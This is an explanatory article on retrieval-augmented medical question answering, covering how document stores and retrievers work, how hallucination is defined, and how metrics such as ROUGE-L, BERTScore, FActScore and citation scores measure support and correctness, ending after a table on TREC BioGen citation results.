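# Medical document collections and hallucination in retrieval-augmented question answering: what they change and how it is measured

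## How a medical question-answering system uses a document store

A medical question-answering system answers questions from patients, students and clinicians in ordinary language. It writes its answers with a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. The model can write a fluent sentence that gives the wrong drug dose, and its training does not cover guidelines published afterwards. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to try to fix both problems. Before the model answers, the system searches a document store, an indexed collection of texts, and gives the model the passages that best match the question. Many developers also add specialised medical collections to the store, such as the full-text papers in the US archive PubMed Central, hoping to reduce false or unsupported answers.

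The evidence is mixed on whether retrieval improves medical answers. One pooled analysis of clinical studies found that it does, but *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) found, based on experts' checks of 800 answers, that a common form of retrieval made them worse. Both findings could be right, since "retrieval" involves several design choices, and a system can go wrong at any of them.

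### One question through the pipeline

One question in that expert evaluation was whether poison ivy is contagious. *Efficient and Reproducible Biomedical Question Answering using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Stuhlmann, Saxer and Fürst, 2025) divides the process of answering such a question into an offline phase, which prepares the document store before any questions arrive, and an online phase, which runs for each question.

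In the offline phase, the developer first cuts textbooks into passages because they are far too long to give to the model whole. For MedRAG, a widely used toolkit, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, 2024) cut textbooks into pieces of at most 1,000 characters and left each PubMed abstract whole. They split the articles of StatPearls, a clinical reference work, by paragraph and attached the headings above each paragraph as its title. A paragraph that opens "It does not spread from person to person" is useless to a search engine without the heading that names the disease.

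The system then indexes the passages. For keyword search, it lists the passages that contain each word. For search by meaning, it converts each passage into a vector, a long row of numbers, and stores that. Stuhlmann and colleagues took 156 minutes to build a keyword index on a sample of 2.4 million PubMed abstracts, and each query then took about 82 milliseconds. Their fastest vector index took 41 minutes to build and 657 milliseconds per query.

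When the question about poison ivy arrives, a component called the retriever scores the passages against it, sorts them, and keeps the top k. There is no agreed value for k. Kim and colleagues kept 16 passages in their expert evaluation, and Xiong and colleagues kept 32 by default. A small k may leave out the one passage that matters, while a large k brings in irrelevant passages.

The system then puts the surviving passages into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes, along with the question and some instructions. Xiong and colleagues asked the model to answer using the documents, which lets it fall back on what it already knows. Stuhlmann and colleagues told the model to use only the documents and to list the PubMed identifiers behind its answer. If the search returns the wrong passages, a model given the first prompt can still answer well from memory, but a model given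 the second has been told to rely only on those passages.

In the last step, the model writes its answer, which the basic pipeline does not check against the passages. In Kim and colleagues' evaluation, the search for the poison ivy question returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, included some of that material in its answer.

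This single-pass design runs one search for every question, whether or not the model needs it. Newer "agentic" systems let the model search several times and decide what to look for next. The single-pass design is still the common one in published medical work, and most of the evidence is about it.

### Ranking by words, by meaning, and by both

BM25, a formula from the 1990s, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. For each word of the question that occurs in a passage, it adds this amount to the passage's score:

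rarity × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length divided by the average length, and "rarity" is a weight that grows as fewer passages contain the word, so "ivy" counts for far more than "is". The developer chooses the constants k₁ (unrelated to the k above) and b. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) sets them to 0.9 and 0.4. With those values, in a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies the rarity weight by 1.0, two by 1.31 and ten by 1.74, and the multiplier stays below 1.9 however often the word occurs. In a passage of twice the average length, a single occurrence multiplies the weight by only 0.84. Each repetition of a word therefore adds less than the one before, and long passages don't score higher simply because they contain more words.

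BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, so it can miss relevant documents that use different words. For example, a patient's query "itchy rash after gardening" shares almost no words with an abstract on Toxicodendron dermatitis, the medical name for poison ivy rash.

Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MedCPT*, built a retriever for this problem at the US National Library of Medicine. MedCPT has two encoders, which are small language models that output vectors. One encoder turns the query q into a vector E(q), the other turns an article's title and abstract d into a vector E(d), and the relevance score is their inner product, E(q)·E(d): multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. The encoders learned from 255 million pairs of a PubMed query and an article that somebody clicked on after typing it. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

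−log [ exp(E(q)·E(d)) / Σ exp(E(q)·E(d′)) ]

where the sum runs over all the articles d′ in the same training batch, including the clicked one. The quantity falls when the clicked article scores higher than the rest, so queries and the articles people chose for them end up close together even if they have no word in common. A second term does the same in the other direction, from article to query, and pairs with more clicks carry more weight.

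This training has limits that matter for patients' questions. A click records that an article looked interesting to someone searching PubMed, and most of those queries were short keywords, unlike the way people describe a symptom such as a rash. Matching by meaning can also be too loose. Jin and colleagues note that a search for the gene MAP3K3 also brings up articles that mention only MAP3K7. On five biomedical search tasks, scored from 0 to 1, MedCPT's retriever alone averaged 0.443, slightly below the 0.454 of BM25, the older keyword method.

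The average rose to 0.510 when Jin and colleagues added a re-ranker, a third model that processes the query and one article together and scores the pair. Re-ranking is too slow to run on millions of articles, so it is only used to reorder a shortlist. Stuhlmann and colleagues used BM25 to select a shortlist from 24 million abstracts and MedCPT's re-ranker to sort it. With 50 candidates, the system answered 90% of its test questions correctly, in about 1.9 seconds each. With 100 candidates, it was slower and slightly less accurate, at 87%.

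Reciprocal rank fusion is a cheaper way to combine the two methods. BM25 scores and inner products lie on different scales, so adding them up would make little sense. Fusion throws the scores away and keeps only the positions. Each document d receives

score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d)

with one term for each list in which it appears. Take a document in third place on the BM25 list and first place on the MedCPT list. Its score is 1/63 + 1/61, or about 0.0323. A document that comes first on one list and is missing from the other gets 1/61, about 0.0164, roughly half as much. The constant 60 makes the formula reward agreement much more than a high position. If the lists are long enough, a document in 61st place on both (2/121, about 0.0165) still beats the one that came first on a single list. That is a sensible rule when both retrievers are decent. It is a worse one when the only passage with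 the answer uses words that BM25 cannot match.

### What goes into the store

Several kinds of text can fill a medical store, and they differ in what they are good for.

- PubMed is a database of citations and abstracts, and MedRAG uses the 23.9 million entries that have both a title and an abstract.
- PubMed Central holds full articles, including the methods, tables and dosing details that an abstract leaves out.
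- Textbooks cover settled knowledge, and the 18 in MedRAG are ones that students use for the US medical licensing examination.
- StatPearls offers short articles for clinicians at the point of care, about 9,300 of them in MedRAG.
- Clinical guidelines state what a professional or public body recommends, and Kim and colleagues drew theirs from nine sources, among them the World Health Organization and the UK's NICE.
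- The general web, or Wikipedia as a tidier stand-in for it, covers nearly everything at very uneven depth.

Most experiments have used abstracts, though a developer might want full papers. Xiong and colleagues left the full-text archive PubMed Central for future work, and Stuhlmann and colleagues dropped questions that ask for a specific fact or a list because these often need the full text. Private material, such as hospital protocols and patients' records, is even rarer in the stores that researchers test. A scoping review, *Retrieval-augmented generation in medicine* (2026), found that research relies mainly on public data.

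A store labeled "medical" can also contain a lot of general text. The one in Kim and colleagues' evaluation held about 55 million passages. Nearly 30 million came from Wikipedia, and 723,000, a little over 1%, came from guidelines. The comic-book passages presumably came from the Wikipedia part.

### Three things called augmentation

In RAG, augmenting a model with PubMed Central means adding its documents to the store. The model itself doesn't change, and the developer can remove a retracted paper by deleting it from the index. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025), a review of 70 studies, says a main reason for the method's popularity is that it needs no costly retraining.

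Fine-tuning uses the same documents differently. The developer trains the model further on them, which changes its parameters, and the model may then answer questions without searching any documents. PMC-LLaMA, for instance, is a version of Meta's LLaMA model that its developers trained further on PubMed Central papers. Despite its name, it did not use PubMed Central as a document store. The two methods can give quite different results. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the general model Llama 2 answered 50.2% of questions correctly on its own and 53.4% with retrieval. MEDITRON, a version of Llama 2 with further training on medical literature, answered 57.0% correctly without retrieval and 60.2% with it.

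The third meaning is data augmentation, in which developers produce synthetic training examples. For example, they might have one model write questions and answers from journal articles, then train a second model on those rather than on the articles themselves. Any mistakes the first model makes go into the training data. Evidence for one of these three methods is not evidence for the others. From here on, "augmentation" means adding documents to the store.

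### Two comparisons

Even in that narrow sense, saying that the specialised collection helps can mean that the model does better with it than with no retrieval, or that the model does better with it than with a general document store. A developer deciding whether to build a search at all needs the first comparison, while one who already runs a search over general documents needs the second.

Xiong and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, show how much the answers can differ. All the figures are percentages of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly, with BM25 and MedCPT fused as the retriever.

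| Store | Average of five question sets | US licensing exam questions | Research questions written from PubMed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 65.0 | 36.0 |
| Wikipedia | 60.1 | 64.6 | 31.0 |
| Textbooks | 57.6 | 65.9 | 31.0 |
| PubMed | 70.3 | 64.3 | 69.0 |

On average, PubMed scores about ten points higher in both comparisons, and textbooks do worse in both. The order reverses on the licensing exam, though the gaps there are about the size of the margin of error. Nearly all of PubMed's advantage comes from two sets of research questions whose answers are in PubMed itself. These questions fairly test whether the system can find a known document, but they are weak evidence of how well it would answer a patient's question, for which no such document may exist.

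Nourbakhsh and colleagues repeated both comparisons on five open-weight models. They used PubMed abstracts and textbooks as the expert stores, and two collections of online health and general questions as the lay stores. Retrieval usually changed the results by only one or two points, and in most settings the results with expert and lay stores differed by two points or less.

### The argument as a set of premises

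The case for adding a specialised collection is intuitive enough that people rarely spell it out. It seems to need at least five premises.

1. The collection holds the needed fact. It must also be a fact that the existing store lacks, or the addition changes nothing.
2. The retriever finds it. A larger store contains more answers, but also more near-misses that compete for the same k places.
3. The model uses it. The right passage can sit in the prompt while the model answers from memory or leans on a different passage.
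4. Nothing else in the answer gets worse. Kim and colleagues describe an answer in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The figure matched the dose in a study that the model cited, but that study had measured how the body processes the drug and did not address which dose is safe.
5. The measure can detect the difference. A multiple-choice score will not register a missing warning, for example.

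The first three premises must all hold for the needed fact to reach the answer. If each held for 80% of questions, independently of the others, the fact would reach the answer only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

The fourth premise depends on how good the model was to begin with. Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly without retrieval, and retrieval corrects a share h of its wrong answers but makes a share s of its right ones wrong. The net change in accuracy is then h(1 − a) − sa. If, for illustration, h = 20% and s = 5%, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 7.5 percentage points, and a model that starts at 90% loses 2.5. Even with the same store, retriever and questions, a benefit measured on an older model may therefore not carry over to its successor.

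## What counts as a hallucination in a medical answer

The arithmetic above treats each answer as right or wrong, but a written answer contains many statements, which can fail in different ways. A statement may be medically false, or it may be true but unsupported by the passages the system retrieved. Researchers call both "hallucination", and some also use the word for a fact that the answer leaves out. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Different models and tasks presumably explain part of that range, but different definitions can also produce very different rates for the same answers.

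### Contradicting a source and going beyond it

The most common distinction, between intrinsic and extrinsic errors, comes from research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had trained raters check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and mark any words that the article did not support. The researchers called an error intrinsic if the summary misused material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material that the article did not contain. More than 70% of the summaries had at least one such error.

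Neither term means "false". One program wrote that a London mayoral election took place in 2016. The article did not give the year, but the year was correct and appeared in the journalist's summary. Maynez and colleagues call this a "factual hallucination" and consider it acceptable if it improves the summary. However, over 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the definitions that later papers usually cite. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 but the article gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine when the article doesn't mention those trials.

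These definitions need a source to compare the text with, and a chatbot that answers from memory has none. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reports that papers on language models had come to use the word only for statements that are false or that nobody can verify. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead separate hallucination from factuality, and define an extrinsic hallucination as a statement inconsistent with the model's training data. If that data ends in 2023 and the model names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, it is out of date but not hallucinating. This definition is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contains. Bang and colleagues had to assume that it included Wikipedia.

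### Two questions about every statement

The answers of a medical system that uses retrieval can be compared with the retrieved passages, but users also need those answers to be true. It therefore makes sense to check separately whether each statement is true according to current medical knowledge and whether the supplied or cited passages support it. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) finds that the usual split between factuality and faithfulness counts a correct statement as faithful even if it contradicts the document that the model received. Checking truth and support separately avoids this problem.

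Suppose someone asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take in 24 hours without a prescription. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), in its benchmark of dosing questions, lists the limit on the US label for Advil, a common brand, as six 200 mg tablets, or 1,200 mg. Doctors can prescribe up to 3,200 mg a day.

| | Supported by the passages | Not supported by the passages |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "At most 1,200 mg", with the label in the prompt | "At most 1,200 mg", with only a trial of pain relief in the prompt |
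| **False** | "Up to 3,200 mg", with a passage on prescription doses that has lost its heading | "Up to 2,400 mg", with the label in the prompt |

The two answers in the top row are the same sentence. In the right-hand cell, the limit came from the model's training, and the only passage the model received was about something else. That passage might have described a 2019 trial by Motov and colleagues, summarised by the American Academy of Family Physicians, in which single doses of 400, 600 and 800 mg relieved pain about equally well. The patient gets the correct limit but cannot check it against the passage.

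The 3,200 mg answer is faithful to its passage, but the passage came from a page on prescription use, and the system separated it from the heading that showed this. A reader treating a headache at home could take more than two and a half times the permitted amount. An outdated leaflet or a misprint in the document collection would cause the same kind of harm.

The 2,400 mg answer contradicts the label in the prompt, so it is an intrinsic error. With only the pain trial in the prompt, the same answer would be extrinsic. A true statement can also be an intrinsic hallucination. If the model receives the passage on prescription doses but answers 1,200 mg from memory, the answer contradicts the source and would lower a faithfulness score, although it is correct and safer than the passage.

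It can also be hard to decide whether a claim is true. *SAFE* (2025) describes an answer in which ChatGPT gave 4,000 mg as the daily limit for paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen. Four sources gave four different limits:

- 4,000 mg;
- 3,000 mg for anyone over 50 kg;
- 2,000 mg;
- the smaller of 4,000 mg and 60 mg per kilogram of body weight.

For an adult who weighs 60 kg, the last rule gives 3,600 mg, so ChatGPT's answer is correct by one source and too high by the other three. The US labels for Tylenol add two more limits, 3,250 mg for regular tablets and 3,000 mg for extra-strength ones. Anyone who scores answers for truth has to choose a reference first, and that choice can change whether an answer counts as correct.

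### Four harder cases

In the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o claimed that 400 mg is the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The claim is unsupported, but a check that only looked for the number in the cited study would pass it. Whether the claim is also false depends on what "safest" means. Patients would probably take it to mean the dose with the least risk. On that reading, the claim is hard to reconcile with the Advil label, which starts at 200 mg and allows 400 mg only when 200 mg has not worked. The claim is consistent with the label if "safest" means the largest single dose that people can take without a prescription.

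A recommendation that was correct under the previous edition of a guideline is false today if the new edition changed it. It is supported if the system retrieves the old edition from the store, and unsupported if the system retrieves only the new one. Researchers disagree about whether to call this a hallucination. Bang and colleagues would not if the old recommendation was in the training data. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, classify claims that follow another edition separately from true hallucinations. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, a different team from the one behind the expert evaluation, do count outdated references as hallucinations. The patient gets the same bad advice under all three definitions, but the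 distinction is useful to the developer, since removing the old edition from the store may be enough to fix the problem.

A true medical statement with an invented reference still includes a false claim about a publication. A count of false medical statements does not include this error. Kim and colleagues, for example, removed the reference lists before their experts judged whether statements were factual, so that the experts could not easily tell which answers had used retrieval. Invented references therefore could not lower the factuality score, and the researchers checked the references separately. Masimov and colleagues use "fabricated attribution" for a related error, where the model cites a real part of a guideline for content that part does not contain. Readers may find this harder to catch than an invented title, which a quick search can expose.

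The last case is an answer that omits a contraindication, a reason a particular patient should not take a drug. An answer might give the correct 1,200 mg limit but leave out that people who have had stomach ulcers should ask a doctor first. Every statement in it is true and supported, so a rater using the grid would find no error, but the answer could hurt someone. To catch the omission, a rater needs a list of what the answer should have contained, such as the must-have statements that Kim and colleagues used to score completeness.

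Some clinical researchers distinguish omission from hallucination for this reason. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, defines omission as leaving out important information that the reference text contains, and hallucination as adding information that it does not support. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also separates the two, and has a third category for inaccuracies.

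### What retrieval could fix and what it could add

Retrieval is best suited to correcting false claims that come from gaps in the model's training data. If the model would otherwise give an incorrect figure of 2,400 mg, putting the drug's label in the prompt supplies the right number. Retrieval can also supply a guideline published after the model was trained. When the model's answer was already right, retrieval can add a source so the patient can check it. This is one of the main reasons to use retrieval in medicine, but accuracy measures show no gain from it because the answer stays the same.

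Retrieval cannot fix other faults. A passage can match the question well and still be wrong, and a retriever cannot settle a disagreement between sources about paracetamol. A model can also reason badly about the right text. In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether a patient's haemoglobin had improved. With the patient's records in its prompt, the model correctly quoted a rise from 9.0 to 11.6, but then answered that the level had not improved. Retrieval also does not stop a model from inventing references, because the model can still cite works from memory alongside the passages it received.

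Some faults can occur only when a system retrieves passages. An answer can be faithful to a retrieved passage that is wrong, which puts it in the "false but supported" cell. Without retrieval, that cell is empty. An answer can also contradict a retrieved passage, or cite one for something it does not show, as the ibuprofen answer does.

Retrieval also seems to make models omit facts they would otherwise have included. Kim and colleagues looked at must-have statements for which the system had retrieved no supporting passage. Llama-3.1-8B's completeness on these statements was 46.7% without retrieval and 39.4% with it, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.1% to 56.4%. When the system did retrieve the evidence and the model cited it, completeness rose from 51.9% to 57.1% for Llama and from 63.7% to 66.8% for GPT-4o.

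A no-retrieval baseline receives no passages, so supplied passages can't support any of its claims. Comparing it with a retrieval system on that measure would favour retrieval regardless of answer quality. The comparison has to use the truth or completeness of the answers, or the references each system cites.

### How published taxonomies change the count

Kim, Jeong and colleagues define medical hallucination broadly, as any case where a model "generates misleading medical content". They sort it into five groups: factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, fabricated sources or guidelines, and incomplete chains of reasoning. These groups contain 12 narrower types. One covers inventions, such as recommending "Penmerol", a drug that does not exist. Another covers conflicts with the input, such as prescribing amoxicillin to a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy.

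The groups are based on supposed causes as well as the errors themselves, so a single statement can fit several of them. Kim, Jeong and colleagues file a false assurance that a drug is safe in pregnancy under decision-making, but it would fit just as well under factual errors. None of the 12 types covers omissions. They also use "factual hallucination" to mean an incorrect statement of fact, although Maynez and colleagues had earlier used it to mean a correct one.

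In Med-HEAL, Liao and colleagues treated every answer that did not match the reference answer as a hallucination. They put 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries to BioMistral-7B, a model further trained on PubMed Central papers, and counted 348 hallucinations. Their six error types are omission, fabrication, reasoning failure, lack of specificity, confusion between documents, and errors of timing. Their example of omission is an answer that lists two of a patient's four discharge drugs and leaves out warfarin, a blood thinner. For lack of specificity, the example is "low" as the answer to a question about potassium when the record has the exact value. Everything in both answers is true and supported, so neither would count as a hallucination under Maynez and colleagues' definition.

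Liao and colleagues then had GPT-4o label the same 348 answers with one or more of three classes based on the work of Kim, Jeong and colleagues. GPT-4o labelled 98.0% as factual errors, 82.2% as incomplete reasoning and 5.2% as fabricated sources. The factual-error label fits nearly every wrong answer, so it does little to identify what went wrong. The 5.2% is also hard to interpret, and is weak evidence that the model rarely invents things. In one example, human reviewers ticked "fabricated source" because the model had made up the cause of a fracture and the operation that followed, although it had not cited any source.

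Masimov and colleagues sort errors by which part of a recommendation is wrong, a method that is more useful for guidelines. Of 59 distinct claims that a clinician confirmed as hallucinations, 25 had a wrong number, such as a shifted cut-off, and 14 misstated the strength or logic of the recommendation. Only six were fabricated attributions. Most of the errors were close to the correct recommendation, so a reader is unlikely to notice them without the guideline at hand.

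Taxonomies also differ on irrelevant answers. *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection* (2023) counts an answer as a hallucination if it conflicts with the facts or has nothing to do with the question, but not if it is on topic but doesn't address the question.

A hypothetical answer shows how much the definition of hallucination matters. Of its ten claims, five are true and supported, three are true but unsupported, one is false but supported, and one is false and unsupported.

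| What counts as a hallucination | Claims counted |
|---|---|
| Any unsupported claim | 4 of 10 |
| Any false claim | 2 of 10 |
| Any claim that is false or unsupported | 5 of 10 |
| Only claims that are both false and unsupported | 1 of 10 |

Maynez and colleagues use the first definition. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) uses the third, which marks a whole response as hallucinated if it contains even one such claim. By that rule, the hallucination rate for this answer is 100%.

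Now suppose the developer adds a specialised collection that supports the three true claims that previously lacked support, and nothing else changes. Unsupported claims fall from four to one, a drop of 75%, but there are still two false claims.

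## How support and correctness are turned into numbers

That new collection may look like an improvement under one measure but not another, so readers of a published result need to know what its measure counts.

### Accuracy on multiple-choice questions

Accuracy is the fraction of questions for which the model picked the correct option. A program can score it without medical judgement, which is a large part of its appeal. With four options per question, random guessing gives about 25%.

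Small differences in accuracy often mean little. The margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. On the 308 questions of MedBullets, a practice set for the US medical licensing exam, a score near 71% has a margin of error of about five points either way. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 71.1% there without retrieval and 70.5% with it, a difference of two questions.

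Multiple-choice accuracy also leaves out most of what a patient reads, such as doses, warnings and sources, and a model can pick the right letter for a bad reason. Masimov and colleagues add that an answer key is a different standard from a guideline that changes every few years, so a high exam score does not show that a model follows the current edition.

### Must-have statements

Kim and colleagues scored written answers against a list of must-have statements, each a single fact that an adequate answer has to include. Half of their 200 questions came from K-QA, a set of real patients' questions for which clinicians had already marked the essential facts. For the other half, from MedBullets, GPT-4o split an expert's explanation into single facts and chose the essential ones. A medical student who labelled 293 of these facts agreed with GPT-4o on 80.9% of them. The 200 questions had 1,924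 must-have statements, nearly ten each on average.

The same list can score the search. Kim and colleagues call a passage relevant if it fully or partly supports at least one must-have statement, and they compute three measures for the top k passages:

- precision at k = relevant passages in the top k / k
- miss rate at k = questions with no relevant passage in the top k / all questions
- coverage at k = must-have statements that at least one of the top k passages supports / all must-have statements

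In an invented example, a question has eight must-have statements, and four of the 16 retrieved passages are relevant. Precision is 25%. Coverage is only 12.5% if the four passages all support the same statement, but 50% if each supports a different one. The question doesn't count as a miss in either case. None of the three measures separates a useless passage from a dangerous one, because a passage that contradicts a must-have statement counts as irrelevant, just like one on an unrelated topic.

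Completeness applies the list to the answer itself:

completeness = (statements fully covered + ½ × statements partly covered) / all must-have statements

An answer that fully covers five of the eight statements, partly covers two and omits one scores (5 + 1)/8, or 75%. Kim and colleagues also report a stricter whole-answer score, which is 1 if the answer fully covers every statement and 0 otherwise, so this answer would get 0. The main weakness of the 75% score is that it weights all statements equally, so an answer that leaves out the warning about stomach ulcers loses one eighth of the maximum score, the same as one that leaves out a less important fact. The list may also penalise a good answer that takes a different but acceptable approach.

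### Similarity to a reference answer

A cheaper method compares the model's answer with one written by an expert. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, then

precision = L / words in the answer
recall = L / words in the reference
ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Efficient and accurate medical AI* tests a medical question-answering system with ROUGE-L and justifies the choice by the measure's emphasis on recall, meaning how much of the reference the answer retains. But ROUGE-L gives every word the same weight, however much it matters to the meaning. Suppose the expert wrote: "An adult with a headache should start with a single dose of 200 mg of ibuprofen." The table scores two invented answers against that sentence, counting each number as one word.

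| Answer | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "An adult with a headache should start with a single dose of 2,000 mg of ibuprofen." | 15 of 16 | 0.94 |
| "You should first try one 200 mg ibuprofen tablet." | 4 of 9 | 0.32 |

The first answer recommends a single dose that is ten times the correct one and above the label's daily maximum, yet it scores almost three times as high as the second answer, which is correct. The error would affect the score even less in a longer answer. A 150-word answer that matched its reference except for that one number would score 0.993.

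BERTScore tries to compare meaning instead. A language model turns every word into a vector that depends on the words around it. Each word aᵢ of the answer is then paired with the most similar word rⱼ of the reference, and the similarities are averaged over the n words of the answer:

precision = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, rⱼ)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Recall is calculated the same way but starting from the reference, and the final score combines the two as in ROUGE-L. The score gives credit for synonyms, but "200" and "2,000" also appear in similar sentences, so their vectors are likely to be close too.

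Tests on medical text support this. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) describes an experiment that altered reports of spine scans. Reversing a negation, such as changing "no fracture" to "fracture", lowered BERTScore by 6.6%, and swapping one body part for another lowered it by 5.3%. Harmless changes to the report's structure lowered it by 11.5%. In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote the conclusions of medical reviews, once from the correct evidence and once from evidence that the researchers had negated. For all six model set-ups, the two sets of conclusions scored within 0.01 of each other, and in four of them the conclusions from negated evidence scored slightly higher.

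The argument for these measures is that they agree with human judgement on average. *MEDEC* (2024), a benchmark for correcting errors in clinical notes, uses BERTScore and a simpler relative of ROUGE-L because earlier work had found that they correlate highly with human judgements of clinical text. But a measure can rank a large batch of texts much as doctors would and still miss a changed number that could harm a patient. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* gives an example from practice, in which directions with a high overlap score can still specify a dose every 4 hours instead of every 12.

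### Counting claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, score an answer one fact at a time. A person or a model splits the answer into atomic facts, short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and then looks up each fact in a chosen source. The score for an answer is

FActScore = facts that the source supports / all facts in the answer

and a model's score is the average over the questions it did not decline. Whole sentences are too coarse for this because many are partly right. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in the study mixed supported and unsupported facts.

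The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check the facts against Wikipedia. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and the search engine Perplexity 71.5%. These averages exclude refusals, and ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests. If a refusal counted as an answer with no supported facts, ChatGPT would score 50.0% and InstructGPT 42.3%, and the gap between them would shrink from about 16 points to 8.

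Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies because these fit the assumptions reasonably well. Medicine fits them badly because sources disagree, for example about the daily limit for paracetamol, and a tenfold dose error is much worse than a wrong year of approval. The score also ignores omissions, so an answer consisting of a single correct fact gets 100%.

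What FActScore measures depends on the source. With a current guideline as the source, it comes close to measuring truth. With the retrieved passages as the source, it measures faithfulness, which *Ragas* (2023), a toolkit for scoring retrieval systems, defines as

faithfulness = statements that can be inferred from the passages / all statements in the answer

Kim and colleagues measured truth by asking doctors to compare each statement with the expert's answer and with established medical knowledge. They also counted a statement as non-factual if nobody could verify it, so a claim that is only unsupported can lower their truth score. As with completeness, they report a share of statements and an all-or-nothing score for whole answers, which can differ widely. The answers in their evaluation had about 20 statements each, so if each statement were correct 95% of the time, independently of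 the others, only 36% of answers would be free of errors (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). Either figure could be reported as the system's factuality.

Scoring tools also define faithfulness differently. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions with five retrieval methods and once with no passages. Faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieval and 0.978 without it. Their tool looked for contradictions, and an answer cannot contradict passages that do not exist. Under the Ragas formula, the answers written without passages should have scored about zero, because that formula credits only claims that can be inferred from the passages.

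The no-retrieval answers scored only 0.287 for relevance to the question, against 0.658 or more with retrieval. The prompt told the model to say when the passages held too little evidence, and presumably it often did. A system that mostly declines to answer can therefore score very high on faithfulness. Answers can also be relevant but poorly supported. Thomo, in *PubMed Retrieval with RAG Techniques*, reports 0.87 for the relevance of a system's answers but only 0.52 for their support in the retrieved text.

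### Citations

Faithfulness compares an answer with everything the model received. Citation measures are narrower and check each statement against the sources attached to it. *DocLens* (2023), a method for scoring medical text, defines two of them:

- citation recall = statements that their cited sources, taken together, fully support / all statements
- citation precision = citations that are needed / all citations

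A citation is needed if it supports the statement by itself, or if the statement loses its support when the citation is removed. Suppose a statement cites three papers. The first two support it only when taken together, and the third is about something else. The statement's recall is 1 and its precision is two thirds.

The rule for calculating precision can matter more than the choice of model. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 answers at 39.5% precision under an earlier benchmark's rule and 72.3% under its own. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), which introduced the earlier benchmark, acknowledges that its checking model could not recognise partial support and so gave lower precision than human raters did.

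The largest public test of medical citations is BioGen, part of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, describe the 2025 edition. Teams answered 30 questions that members of the public had sent to the National Library of Medicine. Each answer could have at most 250 words, and each sentence could cite up to three abstracts from a collection of 26.8 million. Experts then judged whether each cited abstract supported its sentence, contradicted it or did neither. Three scores follow from their judgements:

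- citation coverage = sentences with at least one supporting citation / all sentences
- support rate = supporting citations / all citations
- contradict rate = contradicting citations / all citations

*Generating Long-Form Answers to Biomedical Questions* (Bakker and Kamps) reports on two entries that used the same search and differed only in the model that wrote the answers. The last two rows of the table come from an automatic judge that the organisers ran on these entries.

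| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Citation coverage, experts | 73.8% | 87.6% |
| Support rate, experts | 92.4% | 79.0% |
| Citation coverage, automatic judge | 74.2% | 98.8% |
| Support rate, automatic judge | 98.0% | 98.2% |

In the experts' ratings, the larger model had a higher coverage score than the smaller one because it backed more of its sentences, but a lower support rate because more of its citations failed. A system could raise its support rate by citing nothing for the harder sentences.

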